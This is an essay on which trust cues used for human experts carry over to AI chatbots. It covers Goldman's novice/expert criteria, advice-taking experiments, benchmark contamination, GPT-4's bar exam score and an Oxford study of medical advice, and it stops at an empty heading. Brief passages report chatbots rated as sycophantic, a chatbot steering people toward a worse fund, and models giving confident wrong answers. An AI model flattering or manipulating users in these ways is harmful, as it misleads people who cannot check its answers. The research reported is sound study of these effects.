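# Which signs of trustworthiness in human experts also work for AI systems

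## How a layperson can judge an expert, and when the method carries over to AI

Most people cannot check what a doctor, an engineer or a forensic scientist tells them, so they judge the expert instead. They look at the expert's degrees and past results, how sure the expert sounds, and how the expert handles a hard question. A *cue* is an observable sign like these, from which people infer that a source is reliable. Philosophers use the term "novice/expert problem" for the difficulty of deciding which expert to believe when one lacks the knowledge to check what experts say.

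People now take the same questions to language models, and they have the same difficulty judging the answers. These AI systems learn to predict text and are then trained further to give answers that people or automatic graders rate well. According to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), non-specialists cannot reliably tell whether a model's health advice is clinically appropriate or its analysis of a geopolitical crisis is sound, because they don't know enough about the field. They rely instead on cues they learned from dealing with people. A cue *transfers* to AI if it separates reliable from unreliable AI answers about as well as it separates reliable from unreliable people.

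### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether one man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Current discussion mostly works from the list of criteria in Goldman's *Experts* (2001). Goldman was replying to the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thought this went too far, because a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think that the expert has good ones.

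Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs in some domain and the skill to apply it to new questions. One scientist can judge another by comparing the other's views with her own, but a novice has no views in the domain worth comparing. The novice's problem is hardest when two apparent experts contradict each other, because a general policy of believing what people say can't settle which one to believe. Goldman lists five sources of evidence that might help: the arguments the experts present, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), evidence of interests and biases, and past track records.

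How far a novice can use any of these depends on whether the statements involved are esoteric or exoteric. A novice can check an exoteric statement but not an esoteric one, which belongs to the expert's field. The premises of an expert's argument are largely esoteric, and a novice also struggles to judge how strongly they support the conclusion, so weighing the argument itself seldom helps. A novice can more easily observe how experts perform in a debate. If one expert rebuts every objection and the rival leaves some unanswered, the novice may infer that the first knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman accepts this inference but is wary of it, because a well-coached witness can also give quick, smooth replies.

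A statement can be esoteric when an expert makes it and become exoteric later, as an astronomer's forecast of an eclipse does on the day, when anyone can look up. Goldman therefore thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Agreement and credentials both rest on the opinions of other experts, and a second expert adds no evidence if they would have agreed with the first whether or not the first was right. An expert's interests are among the easier things for an outsider to find out. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors.

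Grundmann (2025), in a chapter also titled *Experts*, goes through a similar list and discards most of it. He gives debating skill no substantial weight, since a quack may debate as well as a competent expert or better, and he limits the use of track records to fields that make predictions a layperson can follow. He keeps agreement among experts, but there is a circularity, because a layperson must already know who the experts are to count them on each side. His solution is for laypeople to trust science as an institution that selects competent members, and to withdraw that trust if they learn that it has stopped working properly.

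All this assumes rivals to compare. Someone who reads a chatbot's reply usually has one answer on the screen, to believe or not.

### The objection that using the criteria takes expertise

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that people use these criteria and that the criteria are appropriate. But he argues that they cannot give a novice grounds for trust that do not already rest on trust, because applying them well takes expertise the novice lacks. Agreement among experts counts only if they are suitably independent. Scientists constantly depend on one another for data, methods and decisions about which lines of research to ignore, and only someone who knows the field can tell when that dependence is excessive. Impressive credentials appear on both sides of lasting disputes; a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences was among the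 scientists who supported campaigns of doubt. Climate sceptics have paymasters and climate researchers rely on grants, but seeing why these pressures differ takes knowledge of how research works. Even a mechanic's record is only partly visible to a driver, who can feel that the new brake pads work but cannot tell whether the old ones needed replacing.

Levy compares the novice's position to epistemic trespassing, in which an expert judges questions in someone else's field. Trespassers are typically unreliable despite their training, so we have little reason to expect a person without training to do better.

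In Levy's view, people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. For example, someone who trusts a university will trust its degrees, and then the people who hold them. A person who starts by trusting unreliable institutions can therefore apply the criteria just as conscientiously and still choose the wrong experts. Levy's reply to critics, *Knowledge about skepticism* (2026), rejects the charge that this is radical scepticism. He accepts that people gain knowledge from experts and that their belief can be rational, but denies that the criteria are its foundation.

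Levy therefore has little advice for novices. He wants societies to change the environment so that the signals people already follow are better guides to reliability, for example by making genuine experts more visible than charlatans and giving reliable news sources a wider reach. There is a precedent in commerce, where government rules, trade associations and stock exchanges developed to replace personal reputation when buyers and sellers could no longer rely on it.

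The objection is strongest in long public disputes where somebody profits from imitating the cues. Levy concedes that a simple comparison of two mechanics can work, and most questions people ask a chatbot are closer to car repair than to climate politics. But the problem returns in one of his own examples. He says he can easily see whether ChatGPT is working as designed, because when it breaks down it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. That test detects a crash, but a wrong answer in good prose looks like the system working, and the people who needed to ask can't tell that it is false.

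His remedy may suit AI better than it suits people, because developers can change the model itself as well as the institutions around it. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind and Google Research call for both, through new credentialing and verification systems and through training that rewards a model for describing its own uncertainty accurately.

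### How a model answers, and a test for its cues

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, adjusting its numerical weights until it predicts well what comes next. The weights come to store a great deal of information about the world. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn high scores from human raters or automatic checks. To answer a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word; the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Because of the draw, the same question can get different answers. The model also works from the whole conversation so far, so earlier turns and small changes of wording can alter the result. Many systems can search the web or run other programs before they reply. Magnus (2025) notes in *On trusting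 chatbots* that engineers may retrain or adjust a system even between major updates, so a user's experience from last month may be with a somewhat different product.

Whether a cue transfers to an AI system depends on why it is informative about people, whether the same cause is present in the AI, and whether the AI can produce the cue without the quality it signals. Fluent technical prose is one example. People who write like physicists mostly picked up the style while learning physics. Someone can learn the style without the substance, but Magnus observes that the two are at least somewhat correlated in ordinary people. A language model learns the style directly from text and can use it as easily when its answer is wrong as when it is right.

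The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is how often the cue appears when the source is right, divided by how often it appears when the source is wrong, and it tells a reader how far to move:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × (frequency of the cue when right ÷ frequency of the cue when wrong)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of competent people and 20% of incompetent people write fluent technical prose. Fluent prose is then four times as common among the competent, so it moves a reader from even odds that the writer is competent to 4 to 1, or 80%. Now suppose that 99% of a model's right answers are fluent and so are 97% of its wrong ones. The ratio is then about 1.02, so fluency raises the probability that an answer is right only from 50% to 50.5%, which is almost no help to the reader.

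An answer can still deserve confidence when the ratio is near 1. If the model gets nine in ten questions of this kind right, a reader who knows that should be 90% confident before seeing the prose and 90.2% confident afterwards. That confidence is justified, but almost all of it comes from the model's record rather than its style. A lack of fluency is more informative. With the same invented figures, 1% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones lack fluency, so a clumsy answer should lower a reader's confidence from 50% to 25%. This warning is useful but rare, since only about two answers in a hundred are clumsy.

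The human half of the example compares people, while the AI half compares answers, which may all come from a single model. Anything fixed for the whole model, such as its maker's name or its score on an exam, is the same for its right and wrong answers, so the ratio between those answers is exactly 1. Such facts can help a user choose a model or decide what odds to start from, but they can't help identify which of a good model's answers are wrong.

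DuVall's master's thesis in philosophy, *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (2026), sets a looser standard. It applies eleven criteria, collected from Goldman, Grundmann and the philosopher Carlo Martini, to language models one at a time, and counts a model with expertise as at least minimally credible if it meets any one of them. This standard is too generous if right and wrong answers meet the criterion equally often. DuVall recognizes this problem in the case of argument. A ready reply to an objection is evidence of expertise in humans because even experts sometimes have no reply they would stand behind, but a model almost always has a reply, so the criterion no longer shows who knows the subject.

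None of this requires deciding whether a language model is an expert in the full sense. Majszak and Sartori (2026) defend the comparison with human experts on similar grounds in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*. They argue that its purpose is to establish that AI can be a source of authority and trust, which leaves open what else AI is.

### The case against trusting chatbots

Magnus describes five ways people decide whether to believe what they read online and argues that each fails or works less well when the text comes from a chatbot.

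- Authority fails because a chatbot has no concern for truth and so is not the sort of thing that could be an authority.
- Plausible style fails because a chatbot writes like an expert whether or not the content is correct.
- Plausible content helps only with rejection: a reader can throw out an absurd claim, but a sensible-sounding one earns no credit from a system that does not distinguish conjecture from assertion.
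- Calibration, by which Magnus means testing a source on things one already knows (the more usual sense is the match between stated confidence and accuracy), can mislead because reliability on one topic says little about the next.
- Sampling, or consulting several sources, gains little if the sources are all chatbots, and if they are not, the reader could have skipped the chatbot.

The first of these, and to some extent the rest, depends on Magnus's premise that a chatbot has a model of discourse but "no model of the world". He asks the reader to imagine a language model that has learned chess from game records mixed with commentary and gossip. It might play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or offer an anecdote about Bobby Fischer instead of a move.

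Magnus reports the best early evidence against his own position. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT-type model only on records of Othello games. It became good at suggesting legal moves, and they found strong evidence that it represented the state of the board internally. Magnus answers that a general chatbot would have at most a virtual model of the game inside its model of discourse, where debates about the game's history or Shakespeare's play could interfere with it. Magnus concedes a lot here. If predicting the records of a game can produce a representation of the board, then predicting text can produce a model of what the text is about. How well that model holds up under interference is a matter of degree that experiments can measure.

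His other main example became outdated sooner. He argued that using a chatbot to write a literature review was like building a chess program out of talk about chess, because citation means consulting sources and a chatbot only continues text. He ran his experiments in 2023 with ChatGPT 3.5, but by 2026 research agents do consult sources. Marchal and colleagues describe systems that check findings against several sources, evaluate their own intermediate reasoning and backtrack when conflicts arise. Models can also evaluate what they find. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models and specialists assessed research papers on whether microbes cause cancer, and the models' long-form answers were as similar to those of individual experts as the experts' answers were to each other. Only three experts evaluated each paper, so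 the human benchmark is rough, but a system that could only produce plausible wording would be unlikely to reach it.

Models do not perform that well on every task. When *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* used a frontier model to evaluate other models' answers, a model that had not been calibrated to expert reasoning agreed with the expert consensus far less on every measure than a calibrated one, and rewriting the prompt did not close the gap. Marchal and colleagues add that false statements remain a problem, that models often confuse established fact with inference or opinion, and that models pursue accuracy largely as a way to earn reward.

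That last observation is close to Magnus's point about concern for truth, but Marchal and colleagues draw a different conclusion from it. On the view they adopt, a system can be a good source without understanding truth, as long as it reliably tracks it. Magnus grants something similar when he says he believes a shop's website that reports an item out of stock. The website has no concern for truth either, but its connection to the stockroom usually works.

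The premise is therefore false as an unqualified statement about the models of 2026, and the argument about authority fails without it. A model may be an authority on one subject and a poor source on another, and we need evidence about its performance to tell which. The point about style doesn't depend on the premise. A model with an excellent grasp of physics still writes its occasional mistakes in a physicist's prose, and as long as it does, the likelihood ratio for fluency stays near 1 however good the model becomes. The remaining methods depend on whether a model marks its guesses as guesses, how unevenly its competence is spread across topics, and how often different models make the same mistake, all of which vary from system to system.

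## How people weigh advice from humans and from AI

Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how people use advice by having them answer a question, receive advice and answer again. The early experiments used human advisers, and later ones added statistical formulas and chatbots, so the results let us compare how people treat advice from each.

### The judge-adviser experiment

The participant, called the judge, first answers a question alone, usually with a number, such as the year an event happened. The experimenter then shows the judge an adviser's answer to the same question. The judge then gives a second estimate, which can repeat the first, match the advice or be something else. Many experimenters pay judges for accuracy to give them a reason to use good advice.

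The usual measure of influence is the *weight of advice*. It is how far the judge moves towards the adviser, as a share of the distance between them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge first thinks a canal opened in 1800, the adviser says 1840, and the judge settles on 1812. The judge has moved 12 years out of a possible 40, so the weight of advice is 0.3. A judge who ignores the adviser scores 0, one who adopts the advice scores 1, and one who averages the two estimates scores 0.5. The formula gives no value when the adviser's estimate matches the judge's first one. A group average of 0.3 may also come from many judges who ignored the advice and a few who copied it.

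When a question has only two possible answers, researchers instead count how often people switch answers. In one experiment in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (2026), people received advice from another person or a computer algorithm. They changed their answer about 30% of the time when the advice differed from it, and more often when the task was hard or their first answer was wrong.

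Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger (2000) asked students for the dates of historical events and then showed them estimates from other students. The students kept roughly 70% of the weight on their own first answers. Yaniv argued that people do this because they know the reasons behind their own estimate but can't see the adviser's. Silvia Bonaccio and Reeshad Dalal found the same habit across the field in their 2006 review. People typically move about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, although averaging the two estimates would be more accurate.

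How much this costs depends on how good the adviser is. If the two make independent errors that don't lean in either direction, and *r* is the adviser's mean squared error divided by the judge's, then a judge who gives the advice a weight of *w* is left with this share of the original squared error:

(1 − *w*)² + *w*² × *r*

The best weight to give advice is 1 ÷ (1 + *r*), where *r* is the adviser's mean squared error divided by the judge's. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, and averaging their estimates leaves 50% of the judge's original squared error. Moving only a third of the way toward the advice leaves 56%, so the judge loses little by discounting it. Discounting does more harm when the adviser is a real expert. If the adviser's typical error is half the judge's, *r* is 0.25 and the best weight is 0.8, which leaves 20% of the squared error, while moving a third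 of the way leaves 47%. But discounting helps when the adviser is poor. If the adviser's typical error is twice the judge's, averaging leaves 125% of the original squared error, so the judge would do better to ignore the advice than to average.

A sensible judge would give more weight to better advisers, and people do this to some extent. Research summarized in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026) shows that people give more weight to advisers who seem reliable, confident or expert, or who have been accurate before, though they still often underweight valuable advice. The right weight for a language model's advice may change from one question to the next.

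### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Before chatbots, most research on machine advice used statistical models, and for some years the results seemed contradictory. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named *algorithm aversion* in a 2015 paper. In their first experiment, participants used MBA students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Some participants first saw how a statistical model performed, some made their own forecasts and saw the results, some did both and some did neither. All of them then chose whether their pay in the next round would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. About two-thirds of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, against about a quarter of those who had. The model was more accurate than the participants, but seeing it make mistakes made people less likely to choose it, even when they had also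 seen themselves do worse.

In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people can give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than from other people, an effect they called *algorithm appreciation*. In one experiment, people estimated a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and estimated again. Everyone saw the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first estimate toward the algorithm's advice, and 30% of the way toward the advice from other people. In a later experiment, professional national security forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result.

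These findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and most of Dietvorst's participants who had not seen their algorithm fail also chose it. The aversion Dietvorst found was a reaction to seeing errors. Laypeople often can't tell when a language model's fluent answer is wrong, so they don't see the errors that would make them cautious, as Dietvorst's participants did.

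Later reviews examine when each reaction occurs. According to a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) described by MIT Sloan (2025), people favour AI when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and don't feel that the task calls for attention to them as individuals. Forecasting share prices meets both conditions better than diagnosing a patient does.

Another meta-analysis, described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, separates people who only evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to take it. Deciders generally prefer human advice, though less so when the matter has little to do with them personally. Evaluators show no significant preference. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) provides an example of the finding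 about evaluators, using moral dilemmas from a *New York Times* column. The 187 participants, who included scholars and clergy, found advice from the older model GPT-4 about as useful as the columnist's, and 57% preferred GPT-4's advice in a direct choice.

### Five experiments with wrong answers

People who ask a chatbot a question often have no answer of their own, unlike the judges in these experiments, who usually start with an estimate. In that case, it may be sensible to say "I don't know". Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do so when AI advice is available.

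Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or of the turtle in the Italian cartoon *Momo*. They could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so that a language model would probably make something up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got the questions wrong. The participants did not see its name.

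In Study 1a, some participants could ask the model each question before answering, and the rest had no AI. About 10% of the requests failed, so from Study 1b on the researchers used recorded answers. In Studies 2 to 4, half of the groups earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 3, the researchers reminded people of these terms at every question. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared on the screen automatically.

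| Study (participants) | Payment for accuracy | Declined to answer: no AI | Declined to answer: AI | Correct: no AI | Correct: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
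| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to the AI almost stopped declining to answer, whether or not they had asked for its answer. They also gave fewer correct answers than people without it. If the advice had only replaced declined answers, the number of correct answers would not have fallen, so some people must have dropped a right answer, or never looked for one, because the AI gave a wrong one. In Study 3 without payment, subtracting the declined and correct answers from the total leaves an error rate of about 40% for people without AI and about 87% for people with it.

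They were also much more confident with AI. In Study 2, their average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. With payment, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people more willing to say "I don't know", and that access to AI would weaken this effect. They found no significant weakening in any of the three studies. Money barely changed how often people declined to answer in Study 2. In Studies 3 and 4 it raised the rate among people with AI from 1 or 2% to 7 or 8%, still far below the rate without AI. Money had a larger effect on their accuracy. In Study 3, people with AI who stood to gain or lose money consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those who didn't, and they got more answers right. Payment made no difference to accuracy among people without AI in Studies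 3 and 4, so the improvement probably came from overruling the AI more often. The group with both AI and payment in Study 3 still answered about three-quarters of the questions wrongly. Under the payment terms, they would lose an average of about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI.

A major limitation is that the researchers chose the questions so that the AI would fail, so these figures don't measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. When the researchers tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the questions, all three failed on the hardest but were often right on the others. Someone who had had good experiences with chatbots could reasonably expect a right answer about a football kit. If the AI had usually been right, declining less often would have been an improvement, but nobody has yet tested whether people would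 decline just as rarely in that case.

Marcoccia and colleagues find this deference striking because people usually give advice too little weight. But their experiments did not record a first estimate, so we can't calculate a weight of advice, and they had no group with a human adviser, so we can't tell how much of the same effect a confident stranger would have had. The contrast may be due as much to when people saw the advice as to the fact that it came from an AI. People who have settled on an answer before seeing advice tend to keep it, which can't happen if they see the AI's answer first. Most people who consult a chatbot probably haven't settled on an answer, since that is usually why they ask.

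### Advice that contradicts one's own judgement

*Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 participants by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. Each participant had a short conversation with another player, decided how much money to give that player, predicted how much the other had given in return, and rated their confidence in the prediction. They then saw an estimate that supposedly came from an AI, made a final prediction, and rated their confidence again. No AI had analysed the conversation, and the researchers had set the estimate above or below the participant's first prediction.

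People became less confident in their answers after receiving advice, and those who rejected the advice lost more confidence. A person could therefore keep the same answer but become less sure of it, and a measure like the weight of advice would show no influence.

Where participants' confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. This is a good way to use advice from a source of unknown quality, because the people who moved were mostly those whose predictions were poor. Where confidence and accuracy were badly matched, confidence had less effect on whether people took the advice.

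AI advice made people more confident in Marcoccia's experiments but less confident in Soleimanof and Neufeld's experiment. The likely reason is that many of Marcoccia's participants had no answer to the film questions until the AI gave them one, whereas Soleimanof and Neufeld's participants had committed to an answer before the AI disagreed. The drop in confidence is weaker evidence than it looks because the experiment lacked a group that received no advice, and some people might have grown less sure just from being asked twice. It also had no human adviser, so the drop may be a response to disagreement from any source.

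### What people say they trust and what they act on

Experiments with money give the clearest comparison between human and AI advisers. The psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes ran three with more than 1,250 people, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* in 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in a news article on the work, *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"), that most participants first said they would rather have financial advice from a human than from an AI. Participants then made a provisional investment, received advice from a human or an AI at random, and could change the amount. Their own money depended on the result. In all three experiments, the AI's advice moved them about as much as the human's.

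In one of the experiments, people who trusted AI less had a stronger preference for a human adviser, but they were no less responsive to the AI's advice. Musso and Kappes suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with whether a particular recommendation seems useful.

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), a poster on earlier work by the same researchers, gives more detail on two experiments of this kind, with 138 and 578 people. Participants played an investment game for 32 rounds in one experiment and 26 in the other. In the smaller experiment, they slightly preferred human advisers, with an average of 57 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). The average weight of advice was 0.43, with no difference between human and AI advisers. The larger experiment replicated these results. However, people with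 strong preferences made more use of advice from the source they favoured, according to a conference abstract on the same two studies (Musso, 2024).

Giving human and AI advice equal weight is right only if the advice is equally good. Musso and Kappes did not test how profitable the AI's recommendations were, so we can't tell from their three experiments whether people followed the AI too much or too little.

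Not every investment experiment finds that human and AI advice have equal influence. In a judge-adviser experiment for Roberts's master's dissertation, 384 people gave more weight to investment advice if they thought it came from a human. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic (inclined to flatter or agree) than the human advisers. But donations were about the same in all three groups, so the chatbots' higher trust ratings did not translate into influence, perhaps because people hold firmer views about charity than about investments.

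What people say about trusting AI is therefore a poor guide to whether its advice will change what they do. This matters more because people often can't tell good advice from bad, as an experiment in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) suggests. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade also moved people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less. The chatbot was just as influential when participants read that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

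People who generally distrust AI may look for a human adviser instead. Their distrust seems to protect them much less once an AI's answer is on the screen, and Marcoccia's fourth study shows that people can be misled even by an answer they did not ask for.

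## Credentials: what passing an exam shows about a person and about a model

Most patients never see a doctor's past results, so they rely on the doctor's licence, which shows that people who know medicine tested the doctor and were satisfied. Developers offer a similar assurance when they report that a language model has passed a medical or legal exam. Models pass these exams, often with very high marks. But the same mark supports fewer conclusions about a model than about a person, because much of what an exam shows about a person is not directly tested by the questions.

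### What a licence shows about a person

Goldman assumes that experts award credentials to trainees who have mastered the methods those experts consider fundamental to the field and who know its fundamental facts or laws. A layperson can therefore infer from a licence that its holder agrees with the profession on the basics. If the profession is wrong about the basics, its licensed members will usually be wrong too.

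An exam covers only a small part of a doctor's work. It may test whether a candidate can diagnose a difficult written case, but not whether they can get a clear account from a frightened patient or copy a dose correctly at the end of a night shift. Examiners can leave these skills out because people who have one of these abilities tend to have the others. Someone who can solve the written case has almost certainly spent years in classrooms and on wards and learned there to question patients, handle routine cases and recognize when a patient needs a specialist.

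Besides an exam, licensing bodies usually require a degree and a period of supervised practice, during which senior colleagues see how the trainee works. A licence also brings duties and penalties, which give people a separate reason to trust its holder.

Inferring general competence from a good exam mark depends on facts about how people learn. The inference makes three assumptions, each of which can be false for a model: that the candidate had not seen the questions beforehand, that the exam measures the ability it is named after, and that people with this ability also have the abilities the exam does not test.

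### Leaked questions and misleading names

A model's training text may contain the exam questions themselves, or close variants of them. Researchers call this *contamination*. Its effect on a score is easy to work out. If a model has memorized the answers to a share *m* of the questions and gets a share *p* of the others right, then:

score = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *p*

Suppose a model would get 60% of unfamiliar questions right. If it has memorized the answers to half the exam, it scores 80%. Someone who reads the score usually doesn't know how much of the exam the model memorized, so they can't work back to the 60%.

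Contamination can happen even when developers act in good faith, as Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks for language models. Developers compete on popular benchmarks and keep the techniques that raise their scores, so over time their methods come to suit those questions. GSM8K, one of the best-known benchmarks, consists of school maths problems. When other researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, models did significantly worse on them, which suggests that contamination had raised the original scores.

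Even an uncontaminated test may measure something other than what its name suggests. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test result supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed to test traits, such as personality, that can't be observed directly. A model's abilities can't be observed directly either, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, and scores on these benchmarks should correlate less with scores for other abilities.

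Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences up to 2024 and found 445 benchmarks, which 29 specialists reviewed. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while 38.2% took material from human exams and other existing sources. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. The review leaves out tests that companies published without peer review, so it may not describe the exams that developers now advertise.

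An exam designed for people can miss a model's weaknesses. AIME is a maths competition that bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. That is fair to students, but a good AIME score does not show that a model can handle large numbers, which has been a weakness of models. Human exams also seldom repeat a question in different words, since a person who can answer one version can normally answer the others. They therefore won't show how much a model's answers depend on the wording.

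Often a test is sound but people infer too much from the scores. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school maths, but they object to treating the same score as a measure of logical reasoning.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known exam result for a language model is GPT-4's score on a simulated bar exam. When OpenAI launched the model in March 2023, it reported that GPT-4 had passed with a score in the top 10% of test-takers. Many US states use this exam, the Uniform Bar Exam, in licensing lawyers. Half of the marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written answers. OpenAI reported a score of 298 out of 400, and most states that use the exam set the pass mark at 270. Tech Brew (2024) reported that a separate paper gave the score as 297, enough to pass everywhere the exam is used.

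In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) looked for the source of the top 10% figure. OpenAI's report did not explain it, and the organization that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. The figure matched a chart for the February exam in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than the usual candidates. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups. For first-time candidates and those who passed, he estimated the spread of scores from official averages and pass rates, so those percentiles are approximate.

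| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The paper's summary gives the 48th percentile instead of the 45th for the whole exam among those who passed. Both figures put GPT-4 slightly below the middle of that group. It ranked near the bottom on written answers, which are closer to a lawyer's work than multiple choice is.

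Even the 15th percentile may be unreliable, because the original researchers marked the written answers by comparing them with sample good answers, rather than as bar examiners would. They did not report using an official marking guide or having any training in bar exam grading, and their marking was not blind at first. The multiple-choice result held up better. When Martínez repeated that part, the model got 75.6% of answers right, compared with 75.7% in the original.

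He also found that the score depended on how he worded the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when he simply asked it to answer, and 79.5% when he gave it detailed instructions and some worked examples. Among people who passed, those results correspond to about the 48th and 82nd percentiles on the multiple-choice half. A published score therefore describes a model together with its testers' instructions, and a member of the public with a legal question will probably type something much closer to the simple request.

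The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* But the dispute is about how GPT-4 ranked, and both sides' figures show that it passed. What a pass means matters more to a client. Martínez points out that the exam tests general legal principles instead of the law of any particular state, and that its multiple-choice questions don't resemble legal practice. These weaknesses also limit what the exam shows about people, but most human candidates have been through law school too. People also take the exam closed-book, while a model has absorbed so much legal text in training that it effectively takes it open-book.

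GPT-4 is now an old model, and its percentile can't be used to judge the models of late 2026. But Martínez's doubts about the exam would still apply to a model that scored higher on it.

### Medical knowledge and real users

An experiment at the University of Oxford tested whether people who consult a model can use its medical knowledge. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios, such as one in which a student suddenly develops a terrible headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

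The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action and did worse at naming conditions.

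Information got lost in both directions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out symptoms from the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. When a model mentioned the right condition, users often left it out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third were correct, so users had to choose among them with little idea how.

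The models caused some of the failures. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The models' exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, covering the same conditions as the scenarios, and the models mostly scored above the usual pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. The researchers also tried replacing the human users with a model that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results predicted the real ones weakly or not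 at all.

A written exam question sets out the relevant facts about the patient. In a clinic, the doctor has to find them by asking, because patients may not know which symptoms are important. Medical training teaches this skill alongside the knowledge that exams test, so a doctor's pass is reasonable evidence of both. The three models had the knowledge but weren't good enough at getting the facts from patients.

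The experiment had no group that consulted a human doctor through the same chat window. Some of the loss might have occurred with a doctor too, so we can't tell how much better a licensed doctor would have done. The participants were also role-playing instead of describing their own symptoms, and the models date from 2024. Bean, Payne and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether their users will benefit.

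### Hard questions and easy ones

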